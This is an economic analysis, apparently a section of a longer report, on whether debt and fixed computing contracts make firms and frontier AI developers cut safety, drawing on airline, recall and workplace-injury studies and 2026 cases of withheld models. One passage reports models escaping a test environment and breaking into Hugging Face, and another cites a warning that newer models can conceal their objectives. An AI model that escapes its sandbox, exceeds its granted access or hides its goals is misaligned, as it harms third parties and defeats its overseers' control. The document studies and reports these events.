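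Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years to test whether bad managers at some airlines caused both low profits and poor safety. The link between low profits and accidents should have weakened if bad managers explained it, but it became stronger. This supports the idea that a fall in profits leads to more accidents, as long as the quality of an airline's management doesn't change much.

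The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones. The differences between the groups were very clear for reported incidents, such as near misses, but too uncertain to rely on for accidents. Among small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may find it easier to raise money.

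Rose's main result is about profits rather than debt. She also tested whether airlines that could pay their interest more easily were safer, but the results were mixed, and among small airlines, those that could pay more easily reported more incidents. This could be because careful airlines may report incidents that careless ones don't. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's review of earlier work, Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Debt overhang would produce this pattern, because at such an airline the creditors have the most to gain from new spending.

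Phillips and Sertsios (2013) studied lost bags and late flights, which are far more common than crashes. Airlines in financial distress mishandled more bags and had fewer on-time arrivals, but service improved once airlines went bankrupt. Bankruptcy pauses most debt payments, so the improvement is what one would expect if those payments had been hurting service. It also counts against the theory that bad management alone explains the problems, since airlines often keep much of their management in bankruptcy. But bankrupt airlines may also cut their schedules, and fewer flights could mean fewer lost bags.

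### Recalls and empty shelves

In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017), Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product. Their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

To separate the effect of money from the effect of bad management, Kini and his co-authors used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found that companies with more debt due at the start of the 2008 financial crisis had more recalls. As in the crisis comparison in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, companies had chosen their repayment dates before they knew that credit would become scarce. But companies with a lot of short-term debt may still have been less careful in other ways.

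Recall counts are a tricky measure of product safety because recalling a defective product also protects customers. A company that finds a defect and says nothing has no recall. If indebted companies hide more defects, recall counts understate the effect of debt on product safety. This bias is smaller if regulators force most recalls.

Supermarkets offer a cleaner measure because empty shelves are easy to observe. In *Running on Empty?*, Matsa (2011) used the records behind the American consumer price index to track out-of-stock products. Supermarket companies that took on a lot of debt ran out of products more often. Matsa thinks they cut their stock to save cash for debt payments, although this could lose them sales and loyal customers.

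In a second study, *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011), Matsa found that competition from Wal-Mart reduced the number of out-of-stock products at supermarkets by about a third. Companies have a strong reason to maintain quality when customers can see that it is poor and shop elsewhere, but customers can't respond this way to defects they don't know about.

### Pressure from lenders

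*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increased after companies breached debt covenants, and attributes the increase to the cost-cutting that creditors demand.

Earlier research mostly found that creditors' involvement was good for companies. This is compatible with the finding on injuries, because lenders can make a business more efficient while its workers get hurt more often. The finding also weakens the hope that the discipline of debt would improve safety, at least at companies already in trouble. It is less relevant to the restrictions lenders impose before they agree to a loan, which could stop a dangerous project from starting.

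### Results that point the other way

Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, as Jensen's theory would predict. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each company with itself over time. Filer and Golbe also counted violations that inspectors found, not injuries, and a company can cut training or maintenance without breaking a rule. These are good reasons to give the result less weight.

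Cohn, Wardlaw and Nestoriak later found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though such buyouts usually add a lot of debt. They think the companies no longer felt pressure to meet short-term profit targets and could focus on running their operations well. If so, a company's owners and their quarterly expectations can affect safety more than the amount of debt does.

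Research on airlines partly supports this idea. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their goal, where a small saving could determine whether they met it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit.

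This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents fall steadily as profits rise. Rose tested for a steady trend and might have missed a pattern in which airlines are safer at both extremes of profitability. The studies also cover different decades, and Madsen's data all come from after the industry's deregulation in 1978. Neither result rules out the other, but together they make it risky to assume that an unprofitable company is always more dangerous than a profitable one.

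A company's attitude to quality may also determine how much it borrows. *Contracting with nonfinancial stakeholders and corporate capital structure* finds that companies offering product warranties have the lowest debt, although the link holds only in manufacturing. A manufacturer that wants customers to trust a ten-year warranty has good reason to keep its debts low. If so, comparing indebted companies with others would make debt look more harmful than it is. Studies that follow the same company over time, or use an outside event, largely avoid this problem.

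### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

A shortage of cash probably affects AI companies in some of the same ways. Much safety work at an AI developer resembles training and maintenance at a factory, because it costs money now and its benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure. Managers who need to save money quickly will find safety work easier to cut than a take-or-pay contract.

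It is less clear when an AI developer counts as short of cash than when an airline does. Airlines pay their bills mainly from ticket sales, so they have less cash when profits fall. OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, so the nearest equivalent would be a failed funding round. The 2008 results are the closest match because they show what happened when companies suddenly couldn't refinance their debts. The largest airlines in Rose's study may be a better guide to Meta or Google, which have large incomes from other businesses, although nobody inspects AI models as closely as regulators inspect airliners.

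The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody knows the starting probability of a disaster and there is no reason to expect debt to raise it by the same percentage. A factory that trains its workers less has a few more sprains and falls, while an AI developer that skips one important test could miss the only warning of a serious flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If financial pressure raised that chance by 5.6 percent, as debt did for injuries, it would become 1.056 percent. The expected damage would rise by $560 million a year, which might be more than the developer saved by spending less on safety.

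Researchers would also find it hard to measure the effect among frontier AI developers. An airline with 100,000 departures a year and the accident rate in Rose's example would have about one accident every three years. The 7.6-point increase in its margin would prevent about one accident every 40 years. Rose could detect the difference only by combining 726 yearly records from 35 airlines, and several earlier studies with less data found little or no link. There are only a handful of frontier developers, most are a decade old or less, and the worst harms people fear have not happened.

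Researchers could instead track how long developers test their models or how much computing power they devote to safety. Filer and Golbe's study gives reason to be cautious about these substitutes, because a company can do well on whatever outsiders measure and save money elsewhere.

The harm from an AI disaster could also fall on different people. A company with a dangerous workplace may have to pay higher wages to attract employees. Airline passengers can choose another carrier, and insurers can raise their prices. The companies in these studies therefore paid for part of the harm they caused, and some still cut safety when money was short. An AI disaster could mostly hurt people who never dealt with the developer. The developer's owners could lose no more than their investment, however large the damage, even if the company had no debt. Its managers, however, have a stronger personal reason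 to be careful than the owner of a distant factory, because a large enough disaster could harm them and their families.

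## Do fixed payments make AI developers less careful? The argument and the objections

Companies short of cash tend to have more injuries, and an AI developer with large bills might cut corners in a similar way. The argument has five premises:

1. Delaying, restricting or withholding a model reduces revenue.
2. Rent, interest and take-or-pay charges fall due anyway.
3. The developer has to make those payments itself.
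4. It cannot cheaply raise other money to fill the gap.
5. When money is short, its managers cut caution before they cut other things.

If all five premises are true, a developer with large fixed obligations will be less careful than it would be without those obligations. Some of the premises are stronger than others, and some are true of one developer but not another.

### Ball's argument about delay

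Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, defended the first premise in June 2026, while the US government was restricting access to the newest models. He argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026).

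Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to train and earns $100 million a week after running costs. A rival will match it 26 weeks after the planned release date, and then the profit disappears. The developer earns:

$100 million × (26 − weeks of delay)

The developer earns $2.6 billion if it releases the model on time, $2.2 billion after a four-week delay and $1.4 billion after a twelve-week delay. Any delay of more than 11 weeks leaves it with less than the model cost.

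The developer faces this pressure whether it paid for the training with savings or a loan, because it has already spent the $1.5 billion and each week of delay costs it $100 million either way. The pressure depends on what rivals do. If every developer waited 12 weeks, the rival's model would also arrive 12 weeks later, and the developer would still have its 26 good weeks.

Ball's second point, which is more closely related to debt, is that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI services worldwide. Nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve the hundred or so companies that a government approves. That is a good argument against restricting models permanently, but a three-month delay is a much smaller problem because the worldwide market is still there afterward.

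### Who owes the money, and who can raise more

The second premise is true of most signed contracts, including Anthropic contracts worth $441 billion. But take-or-pay charges usually start when a site is ready, so the premise will matter more in 2028 than it did in 2026.

The third is only partly true. Fortune (2025) counted $96 billion of debt at OpenAI's partners in November 2025. That total included $28 billion of loans to Blue Owl and the data center developer Crusoe, and $38 billion still under negotiation for Oracle and another developer, Vantage. OpenAI does not owe that money to the banks, but it still has to pay its partners for computing during a delay.

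The fourth premise varies most between companies. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that rent out the same chips, one borrowing at 7 percent and the other at 15 percent. On $1 billion of debt, the second pays $80 million more a year in interest. CoreWeave's bondholders want about 15 percent, so the premise fits CoreWeave well, but CoreWeave doesn't decide when to release a model.

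The argument does not fit Anthropic at present. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on the company's plan to go public, makes the fullest case that computing contracts make pausing too expensive. It claims that any interruption would hit "a balance sheet with no slack", but the prospectus Anthropic published in October contradicts this. Mowshowitz puts the company's funds at $131 billion, while other accounts of the filing put them at $122 billion, and Anthropic raised more in November.

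OpenAI is the hardest case. It loses about $11 billion a quarter, but it could still raise money easily in November 2026, so the premise was false then. The premise could become true within weeks if investors changed their minds.

### What managers would cut first

In December 2025 PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act* said that developers short of funding might ration training runs, slow the growth of their models or put paying customers ahead of research. Rationing training runs would slow AI development, the opposite of what the argument would lead us to expect. Putting customers ahead of research could hurt safety, since safety research competes for the same chips.

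When OpenAI needed to limit its spending in 2026, it dropped or paused data center sites. That also counts against the fifth premise, although outsiders can see an abandoned site much more easily than a shortened safety test.

Cutting safety research would not save a large developer much money. Anthropic spent about $12.1 billion on computing for research and customers in the first half of 2026. If 5 percent of that went to safety research, the share one economic model assumes for a typical developer, ending it all would have saved about $600 million. That would cover only 6 percent of a $10 billion shortfall. Releasing a model three months early could bring in far more than the cut would save, so a developer short of money would probably be more tempted to skip long tests and release delays than to cut its safety teams' budgets.

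### Rivals, shareholders and staff

Developers themselves mostly blame competition. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their central complaint, that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

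The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that week that he had discussed with the White House the "need" to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

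Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

These statements are only moderate evidence that debt matters little, because a developer looks more responsible blaming its rivals than blaming its landlords, which would suggest it is badly run. But people at Meta and Google signed too, and those companies can pay their bills from advertising, so the pressure they feel evidently has little to do with a shortage of cash.

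Shareholders add another kind of pressure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at about $67 billion a year, so it would have to grow about 50 percent a year to reach the lower figure in four years. If that growth stopped for six months and then resumed, revenue in 2030 would be about $280 billion, which would disappoint shareholders, but Anthropic would not owe them anything.

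A pause could also hurt a developer by driving staff away. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that researchers who want to build more capable models would leave a developer that paused and speed up its rivals. This could happen even at a company with no debt.

Most of the cost of delaying a release doesn't come from fixed payments. Anthropic spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for customers. If a delay cost it $2 billion of sales, it would lose about $1.7 billion even if it could stop paying for the computing those customers would have used. Take-or-pay contracts would add about $300 million to the loss.

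The proportions are very different if a developer stops training instead. Its sales hold up for a while, but it may be paying for chips it no longer needs. Anthropic spends about $1.6 billion a month on research computing. If it stopped half of that research for three months, it could save $2.4 billion under flexible contracts but almost nothing under take-or-pay contracts. With take-or-pay contracts, it could still use the chips for safety research, but pausing would not help it pay its bills.

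Rivalry is also part of the reason developers signed many of their large contracts, but those contracts would remain in force if the rivalry eased. If every developer agreed to slow down, Anthropic would have less reason to fear losing customers to OpenAI but would still owe Amazon and Microsoft.

### Models held back in 2026

Developers or the government held back models, or work on them, at least four times between April and July 2026. The table shows each case alongside what happened to the developer's money.

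| Case | Who decided | What happened to the model | The developer's money afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | Anthropic | About 40 organizations got access at first | Annualized revenue rose from $30 billion in early April to over $47 billion by May |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Anthropic suspended both for several weeks | Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, and a share sale raised about $81 billion in November |
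| GPT-5.6, summer | US government | OpenAI delayed the full release and restricted some versions | Quarterly revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion |
| OpenAI's training pause, July | OpenAI | It paused parts of its frontier development | In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion |

Mythos is the best-known case of a developer withholding a model. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It offered Mythos to selected organizations for defensive work and covered the first $100 million of their costs. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paulo Shakarian, who thought this would appeal to companies' security chiefs.

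Investors did not seem to mind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. The essay's explanation is that customers and investors reward visible caution, such as restricted access, but do not reward a decision to slow training because they cannot see it.

It is hard to tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up. Richard Whaling, another researcher Nolan quotes, suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone. If so, part of the restriction cost it nothing. Early estimates suggested Anthropic might charge about five times as much for Mythos as for its previous best model, which would also have reduced the loss.

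The June suspension is a better test of whether Anthropic could afford an interruption, because Anthropic did not choose the date. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two models three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. It had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion for what appears to be the quarter that ended that month. Its 45 percent growth in the following quarter implies that revenue for the June quarter was about $11.6 billion. But customers could still use its older models, and the suspension covered less than three weeks of that quarter.

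In July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. The company also deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI took these steps while losing billions of dollars a quarter, which makes this the best counterexample to a simple version of the argument. It is not a strong one, because OpenAI had never planned to sell that model and the accounts do not give the length of the pause.

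Anthropic had also shown in February that it would give up some revenue on principle. It refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, lost a $200 million contract, and later told a court that the dispute had put billions of dollars in revenue at risk.

None of these cases shows how a developer behaves when it has to choose between a safety delay and making its fixed payments. The developers had plenty of money in every case, and most of the take-or-pay charges had not started. The cases do make it hard to argue that developers already can't afford a short delay.

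### Would lenders insist on safeguards?

Lenders have some reason to favor caution, because they get only their interest if a risky release succeeds and could lose their money if it ruins the company.

But lenders bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, and they also lose money if a delay makes the developer miss payments. Suppose a bank has lent a developer $1 billion and would recover nothing if the developer failed. Releasing a model now adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company, which raises the bank's expected loss by $1 million. Delaying the model adds 0.5 points to the chance that the developer runs out of cash, which raises the bank's expected loss by $5 million. The bank would prefer the release, even if the disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion.

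A guarantee can make lenders even less interested in a developer's safety practices. If Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on Anthropic's chips, they have more reason to study Broadcom's accounts than Anthropic's test results. Broadcom has a reason to care about Anthropic's safety practices because it would bear those losses, but the guarantee also helps it sell chips.

The conditions lenders are known to want are mostly financial. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, lists faster repayment, finished buildings, stronger lease terms and more collateral. Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt. The lenders financing Anthropic's chips release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to Epoch AI. This lets them confirm that there is hardware to secure each part of the loan, but it isn't a check on the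 models that will run on that hardware.

In the public terms of the main deals, CoreWeave's loan conditions concern cash flow, new borrowing, dividends and customer contracts. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus concerns missed payments and the value of the lease, and AMD's warrant rewards purchases and a higher share price. No disclosed term in these deals requires a safety test, rewards a developer for holding a model back, or excuses a payment during a pause in development. Undisclosed terms could still do so. AMD and Nvidia withheld parts of their agreements, and OpenAI and Oracle have not published theirs.

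Anthropic's prospectus mentions safety and regulation in warnings to shareholders. These warnings let the directors say later that investors knew about the dangers, but they do not give a lender the right to stop a release or Anthropic the right to stop paying rent.

### Scarce credit

Lenders can slow AI development by lending less, even if they know nothing about AI safety. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can distort a monthly figure, but other accounts from that autumn also report that borrowing had become harder. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) describes financiers who doubted that the spending could pay off.

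The hyperscalers will need lenders for some time. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. If lenders refused to cover part of the gap, the companies would have to build less or sell shares.

The strongest argument that lenders can slow AI development is that refusing loans reduces computing, and less computing would probably mean slower progress. But a large site takes two to three years to build, so a loan refused in late 2026 mostly reduces the computing available in 2028 and 2029. Loan decisions also don't depend on danger, so a bank may turn down a careful developer with weak finances and lend to a careless one with a rich parent company.

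Scarce credit could also make an existing developer less careful. A company that has already signed its contracts cannot undo them when lenders become nervous, so it needs money from customers sooner. That gives it a reason to release its next model early. Tighter credit could slow construction across the industry while speeding up a particular release.

### When an accident costs more than a delay

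A developer's owners could lose a lot from an accident. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who expects failures by AI agents to lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost customer trust. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

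A delay is worthwhile for the owners if:

reduction in the chance of a ruinous accident > cost of the delay / value of the company to its owners

OpenAI was worth about $1.25 trillion in November 2026. A two-quarter delay that cost it $2 billion would be worthwhile for shareholders if it cut more than 0.16 percentage points from the chance of an accident that wiped out their equity. A delay that cost $6.6 billion would need to cut only about 0.5 points. On these numbers, a rich developer that rushes a dangerous model is making a bad decision for its shareholders.

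The result depends on how investors react to the delay. If it permanently cut OpenAI's valuation by a fifth, the owners would lose about $250 billion, and they would gain overall only if the delay reduced the chance of ruin by about 20 percentage points.

Whether the delay is worthwhile for the owners also depends on how much they have left to lose. If the company were worth only $50 billion after its debts, a delay costing $2 billion would need to reduce the chance of ruin by 4 percentage points for them to break even. Fixed payments reduce caution most when owners have little left to lose, which is the debt overhang problem again.

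Managers would struggle to do this calculation well because they know roughly what a delay costs but can only guess how much it reduces the chance of a disaster. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because newer models are better at concealing their objectives. The formula also counts only harm to the owners, so managers who followed it would be too incautious even if they got every number right.

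### Are the most indebted developers the least careful?

The developers with the largest bills are not the least careful, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had promised to halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Meta has a large advertising income and OpenAI has large losses, so their finances do not explain their equal scores.

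The promises had large gaps. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down in certain circumstances. Meta's promise applied only to models that uniquely enabled a threat, so it might not have covered a danger that rival models already posed.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had not yet signed its contract to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Both cuts came before Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation better than one based on debt, although Anthropic may have been planning for the contracts before it signed them.

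This comparison cannot settle the question, because there are too few developers, they differ in many other ways, and a written policy is a poor measure of what a company does when a launch is at stake. It does show that outsiders cannot rank developers' caution simply by the size of their debts.

### Payment holidays, reserves and disclosure

If fixed payments do make pauses harder, contracts could include a payment holiday, which would let a developer postpone some rent during an agreed safety pause. At the Kentucky campus, Anthropic's rent will average $950 million a year, and the landlord, TeraWulf, would owe about $400 million a year in interest at a rate of 8 percent. During a six-month pause, Anthropic could pay $200 million to cover the interest and add the other $275 million to the end of the lease. TeraWulf's lenders would get their interest on time, but TeraWulf would need spare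 cash for its other costs and any repayments of principal.

The companies would have to agree on lower rent during a safety pause when they sign the contract, because the provider may still owe its lenders the same amount. CoreWeave, for example, has one loan whose repayments stay the same if it gives a customer easier terms. The companies would also need an independent assessor to confirm that the pause was about safety. Otherwise, a developer with weak sales could falsely claim a safety problem to get cheaper rent.

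A force majeure clause, like the one behind Oracle's notice in New Mexico, could give a developer relief if a government banned training, but not if the developer chose to pause. Many such clauses still require a customer to pay its bills, however, so any relief would depend heavily on the wording.

Cash reserves are simpler. In the earlier example, a two-quarter delay adds between $2 billion and $6.6 billion to OpenAI's losses, so a $7 billion reserve would cover it. If OpenAI earned 4 percent on that money in the bank but could otherwise use it to repay debt at 8 percent, the reserve would cost $280 million a year. That is cheap for a company with a $10 billion quarter. But the reserve would cover only the extra loss, and OpenAI would still need investors to fund the $21.8 billion it would lose even without the delay. OpenAI would also have to keep the reserve in cash rather than spend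 it on chips.

Disclosure would show which developers need such help. Chicago Booth warns that AI infrastructure financing is much harder to observe than lending to software companies. Even Anthropic's prospectus has led to very different totals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases, while the total for all its computing commitments has been put at roughly $800 billion. A schedule of what each developer must pay in each of the next 12 quarters, and how much it could cancel, would be more useful than any of these totals. It might also frighten lenders away from the weakest developers, leaving those developers with less slack.

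*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests watching for a different disclosure, in which Anthropic tells shareholders why it has delayed or stopped something important since listing its shares. One such case would be better evidence of how cautious the company is than its policies are.

### Limits on every developer at once

A binding limit on all developers would address the largest source of pressure, which is competition from rivals, but it faces political resistance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Developers would also still owe their fixed payments, so the design of the limit matters.

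Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies several designs, including four from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

| Limit | Effect on a developer's ability to pay its bills |
|---|---|
| Stop improving models and use all computing for customers | Sales continue, so this is the easiest to afford |
| Reserve at least 70 percent of computing for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Affordable if there are enough customers to use the 70 percent |
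| Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Little immediate effect on sales |
| Keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month | Depends on how long the developer must slow down |

The right-hand column is an inference from the contracts, not part of Gan's study. The first limit costs the least, but in Gan's model all computing then goes to customers and none to safety research, so the developer would be no better prepared when the pause ended. Under the second limit, Anthropic would need about three and a half times as much customer demand as it had in the first half of 2026, because only about a fifth of its computing spending in that period went to serving customers.

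Gan also examines a plan in which a developer first puts all its computing into safety research and then resumes development. The plan takes advantage of the growth in computing. If computing doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can match the original pace of research with an eighth of its computing instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety.

In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A cautious version of the plan reduces this to 8 percent, even if safety research is much less productive than expected. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. A safe final model needs at least 17.2 months of full-time safety research, and a rival's progress limits the whole project to 30 months. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no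 plan can meet both the safety target and the deadline.

Under the cautious version, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, and the whole loss falls in the first two years, when the developer would have nothing to sell. At their costs in the third quarter of 2026, two years without revenue would cost Anthropic about $120 billion and OpenAI about $167 billion. Anthropic might just be able to cover this from its cash if its bills stayed the same, but its bills will grow.

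If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, the cheapest version of the pause needs only 7.5 months at the start. That would cost Anthropic about $37 billion and OpenAI about $52 billion if they earned nothing during those months. OpenAI would have to raise more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate while its models were switched off. A government that ordered such a pause would probably also have to let developers postpone rent and take-or-pay charges, and decide how much of the cost their landlords and lenders should bear.
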